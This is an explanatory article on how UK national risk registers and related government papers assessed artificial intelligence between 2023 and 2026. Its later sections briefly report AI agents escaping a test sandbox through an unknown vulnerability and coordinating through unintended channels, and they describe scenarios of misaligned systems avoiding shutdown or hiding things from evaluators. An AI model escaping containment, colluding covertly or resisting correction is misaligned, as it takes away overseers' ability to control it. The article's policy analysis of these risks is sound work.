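# Artificial intelligence in the UK's National Risk Registers, 2023 to 2026

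## How the register scores risks, and what the 2023 edition changed

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the British government's public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from river floods and pandemics to cyber attacks and the collapse of the national electricity grid. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which the Cabinet Office compiles from the work of other departments, the intelligence agencies and outside experts. The first edition came out in 2008, and the most recent in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The 2023 edition treated artificial intelligence as a "chronic" risk, a slow-acting one with no scenario or score, mostly because of the register's method.

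The UK government wrote the *National Risk Register* (2023) for people who plan for emergencies: charities and community groups, businesses (especially those that run critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the assessments. Local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders, use the classified NSRA to produce risk registers for their own areas.

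An entry also affects what the state prepares for. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials draw up a common set of planning assumptions from the impacts of all the risks in the NSRA. These assumptions are the benchmark for general emergency capabilities, which should help whatever the cause of an emergency.

### One risk, from owner to matrix

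A risk has to qualify before it is scored. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published in its evidence an internal guide to the NSRA from before the 2022 assessment. Under that guide, an event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, there had to be credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable. Officials could still hold a proposed risk back because a more likely risk had similar consequences, because the description was too specific, or because there was too little evidence to assess it. They put these proposals on a list of "risks under review".

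The pandemic risk is a good example because so much about it is public. Its owner, the body responsible for assessing it, is the Department of Health and Social Care. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk and excludes highly unlikely variations. For years that scenario was influenza. In the 2017 register, up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). New coronaviruses came under a separate heading, emerging infectious diseases, with a toll of up to 100 deaths. After Covid-19, the government replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic one.

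The owner next uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the assessment period, which since 2023 has been five years for a non-malicious risk such as this one. For terrorism and cyber attacks, assessors instead weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and combine the three into one percentage with a yardstick that intelligence analysts use for terms such as "unlikely". Both kinds of estimate are scored on the same scale of 1 to 5.

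To assess impact, the owner considers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and the Cabinet Office combines them into one overall figure. The table sets the likelihood bands beside two of the impact indicators that the UK government published in 2023. A risk's likelihood and impact scores are independent, so the rows pair them only for convenience.

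| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The highest likelihood band starts at 25% because, according to the government, everything in the NSRA is fairly unlikely. Even so, a pandemic scores high for both likelihood and impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, gives it a 4 for likelihood and a 5, or "catastrophic", for impact.

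The top impact score, 5, does not distinguish between death tolls above 1,000. The two ends of the 2017 influenza range, 20,000 dead and 750,000 dead, would get the same score, as would an event that killed most of the population. Five entries shared the top row of the 2023 matrix: pandemic, failure of the national electricity network, larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and two kinds of nuclear accident. Their scores did not show which would be worst. The scores are therefore little help in ranking extreme risks, though planners can read the scenarios themselves, and for a local emergency service the difference between 20 deaths and 2,000 may well matter more than the difference between two national calamities. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords Select Committee that averaging the different kinds of harm into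 one figure was not meaningful, and he wanted government to publish the components.

Experts from inside and outside government review the scores before they become final. In the 2022 assessment, they worked in groups, some covering a theme such as cyber, others a type of impact, and one the effects on vulnerable people. Their job was to fill gaps, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistent impact scores. They also noted long-term trends, but only as context for the risk the owner had submitted.

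The register then shows the risk as a dot on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Each column represents a likelihood roughly five times that of the column to its left. On the risk's own page, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain the assessors are. Some sensitive risks have no dot of their own on the public matrix. Cyber attacks on infrastructure, for example, share one dot, placed at the group's average position.

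### What changed in 2023

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), the baseline for the 2023 changes, had 38 broad categories, most of them averages of several NSRA risks. It put long-running problems such as antimicrobial resistance and serious organised crime on the same matrix as storms and train crashes.

The 2023 edition covered only acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. It dropped chronic risks, which are continuing challenges that gradually erode the economy, community, way of life or national security, and the UK government promised a separate process for them. The government said the change would make the register easier to use, because emergency planners need to know what they might have to respond to, whereas chronic risks tend to need changes in policy or strategy.

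There was also a technical reason, as chronic risks had never fitted the scoring method well. Under the internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, owners had to write the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set time, which treats a lasting condition somewhat like an event. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the NSRA for the Cabinet Office, reported that chronic risks were difficult to define and quantify and could confuse local planners. It recommended a "separate but linked" process for them. The link matters because a chronic risk can make an acute one more likely or worse, as climate change does with floods.

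The second change was that the public register followed the structure and content of the secret NSRA for the first time. It covered 89 risks. The government said it had withheld information in only a few cases, for national security or commercial reasons. It argued that businesses and local responders can't prepare for risks they know little about.

The third change concerned time. In 2020 a risk had to be one that could plausibly occur in the next two years, but HM Government's published matrix showed its chance of occurring in the next year. The 2023 edition extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years, on the grounds that risk owners could assess them with confidence that far ahead. The period for malicious risks stayed at two years because, as the Cabinet Office had explained in March 2022, uncertainty about attackers "becomes unacceptably high" beyond that. The 2017 register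 had already used a five-year period for pandemics, so the 2023 edition partly returned to an older practice.

The government also made smaller revisions. After Covid-19, it added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services and updated the one for disruption to education. By December 2023, according to a UK government progress report (2023), it had also moved the NSRA to a rolling process, in which owners can update a risk more often if necessary.

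### How the period affects the score

The length of the period can change a score even when the danger stays the same. If a scenario has a constant chance *p* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take a yearly chance of 2%:

- over two years, 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%, a score of 3
- over five years, 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, a score of 4

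An accident and an attack that are equally likely in any given year can land in different columns because their percentages cover different lengths of time. Around the boundary between columns 3 and 4, this happens when the yearly chance is roughly 1.0% to 2.5%, and there are similar ranges at the other boundaries. The UK government says the common scale allows like-for-like comparison between malicious and non-malicious risks, but this is true only if the reader takes the different periods into account. Comparisons between editions need the same care, since a storm or a power cut could have moved right on the matrix after 2020 only because the assessment period grew.

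Neither the two-year nor the five-year period shows whether a risk is rising or falling. Suppose the chance of an accident doubles each year, from 0.5% in the first year to 8% in the fifth. Its chance over the five years is about 14.7%, which scores 4. A risk with a steady yearly chance of about 3.1% gets the same five-year total and score, although by the fifth year the rising risk is more than twice as likely and still climbing. Over a two-year period, the rising risk would look even less likely, at 1.5%.

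Danger that lies mostly beyond the fifth year has little effect on the likelihood score. For example, an event might have a yearly chance of 0.01% for five years and 5% for the next ten. Its five-year chance is about 0.05%, which earns the lowest score, but its fifteen-year chance is about 40%, which would earn the highest. Frequent updates would eventually pick up the change, but by then there may be little time left for precautions that take years to build.

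### The reviews, and the government's replies

Parliament had questioned the assessment's short timeframe before the 2023 changes. The Lords committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and saw a version of the NSRA. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, defended the two-year period then in force, saying that a short timeframe let his staff give a more nuanced account and that uncertainty grew the further ahead they looked. Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the committee. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute used the term "velocity" for the speed at which a risk can go from unlikely to likely, and called a failure to notice it a significant blind spot.

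Short assessment periods don't remove the uncertainty that Hargreaves was right to raise. The House of Lords Select Committee noted that even under the existing method, likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for attacks, which is wider than a column of the matrix. The committee concluded that the two-year period undervalued chronic and low-likelihood risks and would leave assessments of fast-changing risks out of date. It asked for a five-year period with annual reassessment, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks of unpredictable timing and the most significant risks.

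The Royal Academy of Engineering found that short periods limit the use of foresight techniques and may leave too little time to build defences, while periods that are too long make it unclear who should act. It recommended that government adapt the review cycle to risks that evolve at different speeds.

The Cabinet Office agreed to periods of up to five years "where appropriate", to continuous updating and to separate treatment of chronic risks. It did not respond to the 15-year proposal. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, raised this in a debate on 12 January 2023 (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023), asking whether government would look further than five years. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister, conceded that "the main focus is on the next five years" and offered to discuss it with him later. In the same speech she named AI and climate change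 as chronic risks.

The other complaint was that one scenario can't represent a whole risk. The Covid-19 pandemic had shown this, since the large scenario was for influenza and the small one was for diseases like Covid-19. Three current or former chief scientific advisers urged the Lords committee to consider several scenarios for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that a single scenario can hide cumulative risk. For example, if a danger could take ten independent forms, each with a 0.15% chance, each would score 1, but the chance of at least one happening is about 1.5%, which would score 3.

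The government accepted this in part. It agreed to add scenarios where they would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ. The 2023 edition includes some, such as separate entries for national and regional power failures.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's report on preparedness then made a better approach to risk assessment its third recommendation. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*, Paul Taylor, a trustee of the Academy, said the Inquiry had exposed "strategic flaws" in how Britain assesses its risks. In its July 2025 update on the recommendation, the UK government (2025) promised a review of the NSRA method, to begin late that year. The review would consider how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. The government had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot of a different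 approach that compares the impact of a range of scenarios with the country's capacity to respond. The Academy had proposed this approach in its original review, partly because likelihood is hard to estimate.

None of the commitments in that update lengthened the assessment periods. The government instead pointed to its Chronic Risks Analysis, a separate publication on 26 medium-term and long-term risks. The House of Lords has since returned to the question of timeframes through a new committee on national resilience, appointed in January 2026 and due to report by 30 November 2026. The committee's remit included how risks connect across timeframes, as the Hazards Forum (2026) noted in its submission.

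## What the 2023 register said about AI, and how it was read

The government published the 2023 register on 3 August 2023. AI comes up in three places before the risk summaries begin, in passages totalling fewer than 300 words of the 192-page document. The government called AI a risk in these passages but did not describe any event in which AI does harm.

### The three passages

The first passage on AI is one sentence in the foreword by Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister. After mentioning the invasion of Ukraine, Covid-19 and climate change, Dowden (2023) wrote that technologies such as AI were "transforming our world" and brought opportunities but also "a number of risks".

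The second comes in the chapter on method, under the heading "Chronic risks". HM Government first cited the link between climate change and floods, and gave the example of a pandemic in which antibiotics no longer work and more people die of secondary infections. It then described AI as "another risk being examined by the government", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, it said AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation or, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness.

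The 2023 register identified which emergencies to worry about from climate change and antibiotic resistance, but did not do so for AI, even though the government had just written that AI's implications were partly acute. Lost competitiveness is a gradual harm, and the wording does not make clear whether the danger was using AI badly or using too little of it. Disinformation is harder to classify. In 2020 the government gave it its own summary among the malicious attacks, right after cyber attacks, but none of the 89 risks in the 2023 edition has that name. The closest is an attack on government, whose scenario includes interference in elections.

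The third passage is a short entry, mostly about policy, headed "Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their capabilities". It opens with the opportunities, such as faster progress in pharmaceuticals. The Foundation Models Taskforce, a government team working on large general-purpose AI models, aimed to bring these about sooner. The government then acknowledged "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about AI's "transformative impact". It repeated a point from the Integrated Review Refresh, its March 2023 update of foreign and security policy, that areas of strategic advantage, including AI, also bring some vulnerability.

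Two commitments in the entry, both still plans in August 2023, concerned risk directly. Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, where countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the risks. It would also set up the "central risk function" that ministers had promised in that year's white paper, to identify and monitor risks from AI.

The entry doesn't name any harms. The entries next to it are much more concrete: drug-resistant infections cause an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, and serious and organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year.

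### A risk without a scenario

Each of the 89 listed risks had a reasonable worst-case scenario, and nearly all had a statement of the response capabilities needed, meaning people, equipment and plans. The page on cyber attacks against transport was an exception, with no such statement. AI had neither a scenario nor a statement of capabilities. It also had no score, but that was less unusual, since the government left a few of the listed risks, including a conventional attack on the UK mainland, off the public matrix.

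The AI entry gave planners no scenario to rehearse, which matters more to them than the missing score. In the scenario for a cyber attack on a major telecoms network, by contrast, millions of customers lose service, many of them can't reach 999, and the disruption could last up to 72 hours or, in some cases, for weeks or months. A hospital or a council can plan for those conditions.

Officials could in principle have built a scenario around one AI event, despite AI's many possible uses, as they did for drones. HM Government noted that people could misuse drones in multiple ways, then picked one, disruption at an airport. It scored the risk 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and listed specialised police counter-drone capabilities as part of the response. However, officials had a real drone case to work from, the 2018 disruption at Gatwick, and they cited no comparable incident for AI.

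None of the 89 risk titles mentions AI. It is also absent from the 59 summaries on terrorism, cyber attacks, state threats, geographic and diplomatic risks, and accidents and systems failures, where one would most expect it to appear as a cause of other risks or as something that makes them worse. The closest reference is a remark in the telecoms summary that state and other attackers were seeking an advantage through "advanced technological capabilities".

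Timing probably explains some of this. The government finalised the underlying classified assessment in autumn 2022, either before or within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention. The AI entry refers to policies from 2023, so officials must have written it after the assessment was finished.

The method also explains some of it, since officials plan for common consequences, whatever the cause. The possible causes they gave for a national power failure were extreme weather, a cyber attack and cascading technical faults. If an AI system contributed to such a failure, a hospital running on its generators would face much the same emergency. This is a fair defence where AI leads to an emergency already on the list, but not where it leads to one that isn't. The method also doesn't show whether AI is making the listed emergencies more likely.

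### Opposite headlines

On the day of publication, Tech Monitor (2023) reported that the government had flagged AI as a strategic risk and that it had never appeared in the register before. Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* (2023) made much the same claim. OODA Loop (2023) went further, describing AI as "officially classed as a security threat to the UK for the first time". A day after publication, *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), in Civil Service World, a news site for officials, reported instead that the government had dropped chronic risks, including AI, from the register.

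The 2020 edition contradicts both accounts. It mentioned AI in a section on long-term trends, which said that AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work. Much of the change might be beneficial, it said, but everyone should "remain aware" of it and work through the implications. The government said it had not assessed the likelihood or impact of any of these trends. AI had no summary of its own and was not among the 38 categories on the matrix.

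So AI had appeared in the register before 2023, but the 2023 edition, unlike its predecessor, called it a risk and gave it a heading. The government said it was still examining the risk and gave only two examples, disinformation and lost competitiveness, so "officially classed as a security threat" is too strong.

It is also wrong to say that AI was "dropped", because it had no entry to begin with. Only two of the four chronic risks that the government described in 2023 had lost an entry.

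| Chronic risk described in 2023 | Treatment in the 2020 edition | Lost an entry in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial resistance | its own summary and a place on the matrix | yes |
| Serious and organised crime | five summaries and three places on the matrix | yes |
| Climate change | a long-term trend, with no score | no |
| AI | a long-term trend, in a paragraph shared with quantum technologies, with no score | no |

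The government's wording made Owen's mistake easy to make. Just after explaining that it had removed the chronic risks included in 2020, it introduced the four entries as examples of "chronic risks previously found in the NRR". Anyone who took that literally would conclude that AI had once had an entry. The phrase is only loosely true of AI, which the 2020 document mentioned but did not give an entry. The most accurate of these reports was Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023), which described AI as one of four chronic risks highlighted alongside the 89 threats.

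The Labour MP Darren Jones made a different complaint, tweeting that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it, Tech Monitor reported. He was right that the register said little about AI. His second claim is more debatable, since the government could point to the summit and the central risk function, although neither existed yet. Jones wanted the Prime Minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council, and the G7 countries to work with technology companies on faster investment in AI safety.

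In the launch statements that Security World Market (2023) published, Dowden spoke about energy security, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, spoke about terrorism, conflict and natural disasters. The only person quoted there who mentioned AI was James Ginns, head of risk management policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks.

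### What specialists said about AI's place

Ginns mostly welcomed the register. He praised the greater transparency and said he looked forward to supporting the government's work on chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity". He did not object to treating AI as a chronic risk.

His organisation, CLTR, was more critical in its longer assessment, *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). It listed AI first among ten areas for improvement, on the grounds that AI risks were "missing from the acute risks". As examples of acute effects, it said AI could make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse. But it welcomed the promised central risk function.

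The government had left out chronic risks to keep the register useful to emergency planners. That doesn't answer CLTR's complaint, which was about AI's acute effects, and the government had itself written that AI had some. The argument about common consequences is a better reply. All of CLTR's examples involve AI worsening a danger that exists without it, so officials could have largely met the objection without a new entry, for instance by adding AI to the variations that many of the summaries already list.

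### Wider criticism

Other comments were about chronic risks in general, with AI as only one example. CLTR argued that because chronic risks had been taken out of the register, it was important to assess them promptly and thoroughly elsewhere. It wanted the assessment to include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead. The register gave no timescale for the separate process the government had promised.

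Robert Hall, a former executive director of the business network Resilience First, made a similar point in a review for *Professional Security Magazine* (Rowe, 2023, *UK risk register digest*). Hall thought it "a shame" that the government had not updated the chronic risks, given how serious they are. He also wanted to assess every risk over at least ten years, because a short period "inhibits discussion of emerging risk". The government had cited uncertainty to defend the two-year limit for attacks, but it gave no reason in the register for the five-year limit on other risks.

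Hall counted the spread of AI among the big changes since 2020 and repeated the government's position that AI was a previously named chronic risk. He made no separate argument about where it belonged. He also suggested that if the list of risks keeps growing, government should perhaps concentrate more on generic consequences and preparations than on specific causes, which would make a missing AI entry matter less.

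*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing paper from the same month, covered the UK's overall readiness for AI. CLTR wrote it with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged the UK "inadequately resilient" to the risks from AI. They warned that delay could lead to widespread harm, or to so much fear of AI that the country would miss out on its benefits. The second concern is close to the government's own worry about competitiveness.

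The paper sorts AI risks differently from the register. Its categories follow the life of an AI system, from design and training through first use to its longer-term spread through society, so that each risk can be tackled as near to its source as possible. The authors did not try to score or rank the risks, but some of their recommendations would still have been useful to people who write emergency scenarios. They asked for AI incidents to be systematically collected and analysed, which would have provided the kind of evidence that Gatwick provided for drones. They also wanted government to draw "red lines" in critical infrastructure, so that people, not autonomous AI agents, stay in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

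In the white paper, ministers had favoured broad principles over measures that might discourage investment. Janjeva and colleagues saw a mismatch between that approach and the Prime Minister's frequent talk of AI safety, which they attributed to a lack of agreement about what the risks are and how to categorise them. They wrote that climate scientists largely agreed on which dangers mattered most, while AI researchers still disagreed. A department asked to write one reasonable worst-case scenario for AI in 2023 would have had to choose between the researchers' views.

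## How government assessed AI outside the register

Officials at the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, faced the same disagreement among researchers and wrote five scenarios instead of one. They published them in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) on 25 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was an annex to a discussion paper that the UK Government (2023) wrote for the summit. The discussion paper covers the misuse of AI, its social harms and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

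The annex covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and looks ahead to 2030, further than the register does. It is based on a review of existing research and consultations with more than 50 experts, conducted from April to September 2023. The experts' estimates of when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and also included never. The annex is public but is not a statement of government policy.

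### Five scenarios for 2030

The team started from five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter a great deal and could still go either way:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update from the Government Office for Science, describes how the team then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

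| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Who controls it | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | autonomous agents that plan and learn new skills | open-source developers, after a breakthrough in the late 2020s | accidents, severe cyber attacks, terrorists trying to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | fairly narrow systems that automate many jobs | a few large companies | unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
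| AI "Wild West" | moderately capable systems of many kinds | large companies, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states | fraud, voice cloning and theft of trade secrets on a large scale |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | a system that its maker calls AGI | one large company, with rivals close behind | evaluators can't tell whether the system is hiding something |
| AI disappoints | somewhat better than in 2023 | large companies, with smaller ones catching up | errors, misuse and stagnant productivity |

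The Government Office for Science wrote that scenarios "are not predictions" and gave them no probabilities. Readers can't infer probabilities from the selection either, because the experts voted for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones. The team also left out benign futures and any new government policy, so that policymakers could test their own ideas against difficult conditions. The five troubled scenarios are therefore not evidence that a troubled future is likely.

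The scenarios help a department test whether its plans would work in several different futures. They are less useful to an emergency planner, because they describe the state of the world in 2030 but do not cover the casualties, duration and response capabilities that a planner would look for in the register.

The team promised a fuller account "shortly", but the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2025) appeared eighteen months later. AI had advanced by then. In 2023 the office had described AutoGPT, an early AI agent, as frequently getting stuck in a loop, and highly autonomous agents do not arrive until the late 2020s in its first scenario.

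*Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament in September 2026, described incidents with such agents that summer (Narayan, 2026). One agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody intended them to have. The 2023 scenario was roughly right about the behaviour but wrong about where it would first cause alarm. In that scenario, open-source developers released the agents, whereas these incidents happened during testing and development at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. Narayan added that existing good security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

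For the 2026 update, officials added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and wrote five new scenarios. These range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Officials again declined to estimate how likely each scenario was.

### Existential risk in the scenarios papers

In 2023 the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten human existence. It also reported that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to gain some control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and be able to use that control and overcome people's attempts to intervene.

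The paper describes three routes:

- **Misalignment:** a highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **A single point of failure:** one company pulls so far ahead that its model underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people hand over more and more control until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't fully understand.

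According to the executive summary, AI could pose an existential threat only if it could avoid being switched off. That condition fits misalignment much better than overreliance, where people might still be able to switch the AI off but be unable to bear the consequences.

These findings could not show whether the risk belonged in the National Risk Register, because "very low likelihood" could mean a figure above or below the usual 1 in 100,000 threshold. There were also no agreed tests for the characteristics that worried experts most, such as self-replication or behaving differently in training and in use. The office warned that concentrating on unpredictable future risks while neglecting clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and argued that work on today's harms was good preparation for some later ones.

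None of the 2023 scenarios includes an existential catastrophe. "Advanced AI on a knife edge" comes closest, but it ends with researchers still worried that the system could improve itself out of control. In its more strongly worded 2026 update, the Government Office for Science wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It listed AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

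### A forecast with percentages

The other annex, the Government Office for Science's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2023), did judge likelihoods. It covers AI that creates content such as text, images and video, but excludes military uses. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as open research, and looks only about 18 months ahead because the field was moving so fast. On its likelihood scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%, "highly unlikely" 10–20% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

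One judgement was that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". An unlikely event can still get the top likelihood score in the register, which applies to any chance above 25%. So within three months of publishing a register in which AI had no score, the government had put a rough probability on one form of AI misuse. That judgement covered a period not much shorter than the two years the government uses for malicious risks. This means likelihood was not the main obstacle to scoring AI, at least for near-term misuse. But officials could not necessarily have scored it that summer, because fully automated hacking is a capability, and to score its impact they would have needed a particular attack on a particular target.

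The hacking judgement narrowly held. In a parliamentary debate on AI safety that Westminster Brief carried, an MP cited a November 2025 report from Anthropic of a large cyber attack driven almost entirely by AI. The judgement was about fully AI-driven hacking, and its 18-month period had ended in April 2025. A single result can't show whether 25–35% was the right probability, since events with that probability usually don't happen.

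The paper also judged it unlikely that progress would slow before 2025, and progress did not slow. It judged it highly unlikely that open-source models would overtake the best commercial ones by then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close enough to unsettle assumptions about American leadership, but open models stayed behind. The paper said synthetic media "could" make up a large share of online content by 2026 but gave no probability, so it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong.

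Officials' description of the technology went out of date sooner than their forecasts. In 2023 they called experiments in using AI to discover software vulnerabilities "significantly less mature" than its use in phishing or copying malware. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute has since found that the length of cyber task that frontier models can reliably complete doubled every five months from late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) reported that two pilots with frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Officials could make sound judgements over 18 months, but a reader who relied on those judgements a year or two later would have had a poor idea of the danger.

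### The AI risk register

The scenarios and forecasts were one-off papers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the promised central risk function in autumn 2023 to provide continuous monitoring, naming it the Central AI Risk Function. Its main product is the AI risk register, an internal list separate from the National Risk Register.

The government originally planned to let outsiders use its AI risk register. In February 2024, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the response to consultation on the 2023 white paper, announced a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. The department would consult on the AI risk register that year, and the finished version would be "a single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, government departments and external groups. It would also help officials spot risks that fell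 between regulators' remits.

Nearly everything else known about the register comes from short written answers to Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bhatti (2024) explained that the risk function owned and managed the register, monitored its risks and identified an owner for each from across government. There was no single deadline for acting on a newly listed risk because, as Bhatti wrote two days later, the right plan depended on the risk and another department was often in the lead. The arrangement resembles the one behind the National Risk Register.

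When an MP asked how many risks the register contained, DSIT gave no number but said, in the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), that publication "will commence from Spring 2024". In September 2024, after the change of government, Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not repeat that commitment and said only that the register identified individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helped government reduce their likelihood and impact. In December, a peer asked whether ministers would introduce the register their predecessors had announced. Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks".

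The government has kept its AI risk register internal. In the most informative later answer, given in February, Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) told an MP that the register covered the "full spectrum" of AI risks, with defence now among them, and that it included loss-of-control scenarios. In these answers, ministers have not said how those scenarios unfold, how far ahead the register assesses risks or whether it scores them as the National Risk Register does.

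The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a list secret, since a detailed account of how someone could misuse AI might help an attacker. But it publishes scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in the National Risk Register without the sensitive details, and it could do the same for AI. Until it does, hospitals and local resilience forums can't plan around its AI scenarios, and outside experts can't challenge them.

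It is also unclear who now owns the AI risk register. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. The UK Government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AI strategy and the AI Security Institute as moving to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the risk function or its register. The Cabinet Office would be the natural home for them, because the risk function worked closely with the institute. Yet the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, guidance from September 2026, still encouraged departments to share their logs of AI risks with a team in DSIT, which no longer existed. If the register did move to the Cabinet Office, that department would be responsible for both it and the National Risk Register.

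### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025 the UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which came out of the separate process for chronic risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it. It covers risks ranging from climate change to plant pests. The analysis is publicly available and intended for emergency planners, businesses, academics and policymakers, and there are also versions tailored for policymakers.

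The government did not score chronic risks, arguing that traditional assessments of probability and impact work less well for them because they are "systemic and enduring". An assessor can estimate how likely a dam is to fail in the next five years and how many people would die. But AI is already producing biased decisions and convincing fraud, so the chance that it will do so in the next five years is close to 100%. The important things to assess are how quickly the harm grows, where it spreads and what else it makes worse, none of which a dot on a matrix of probability and impact can show.

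Officials used "futures and systems thinking" instead of scores. They first gathered evidence on each risk's current state and had experts inside and outside government challenge it. For the futures part, they worked out several ways each risk could develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, workshops. For the systems part, they mapped how the risks affect each other and which acute emergencies they could cause or worsen.

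The UK Government suggests that an organisation pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, companies try to hire more cyber defenders, and a skills shortage leaves many exposed. The organisation then traces the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, and chooses three actions to prioritise.

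This method doesn't allow the risks to be compared, so a minister with money for one more programme can't tell from the analysis whether AI deserves it more than foodborne disease does. The analysis is also a snapshot, which the government plans to replace before the end of this Parliament, a long interval for AI even if it is reasonable for an ageing population.

### The AI chapter

The four-page chapter on AI concentrates on frontier systems. It attributes their rapid progress to breakthroughs in machine learning, large datasets and growing computing power. It states that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 review. The abilities it describes, such as passing exams and making images from text prompts, are also those that drew attention in 2023. It does not discuss autonomous agents.

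Its list of harms includes biased decisions, corrupted training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and higher energy use. It also includes economic harms, such as fewer people paying income tax if companies automate enough work. The two short-term trajectories are that AI-enabled disinformation reduces trust in government and the media, and that open-source models help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race will make international agreement harder.

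Parts of this closely resemble the 2023 scenarios. The expected public debate about work and education also appears in "AI disrupts the workforce", and the difficulty of reaching a global consensus also appears in the AI "Wild West" scenario. The chapter has no equivalent of the autonomous agents in the first scenario or the system in the fourth that might evade its guardrails.

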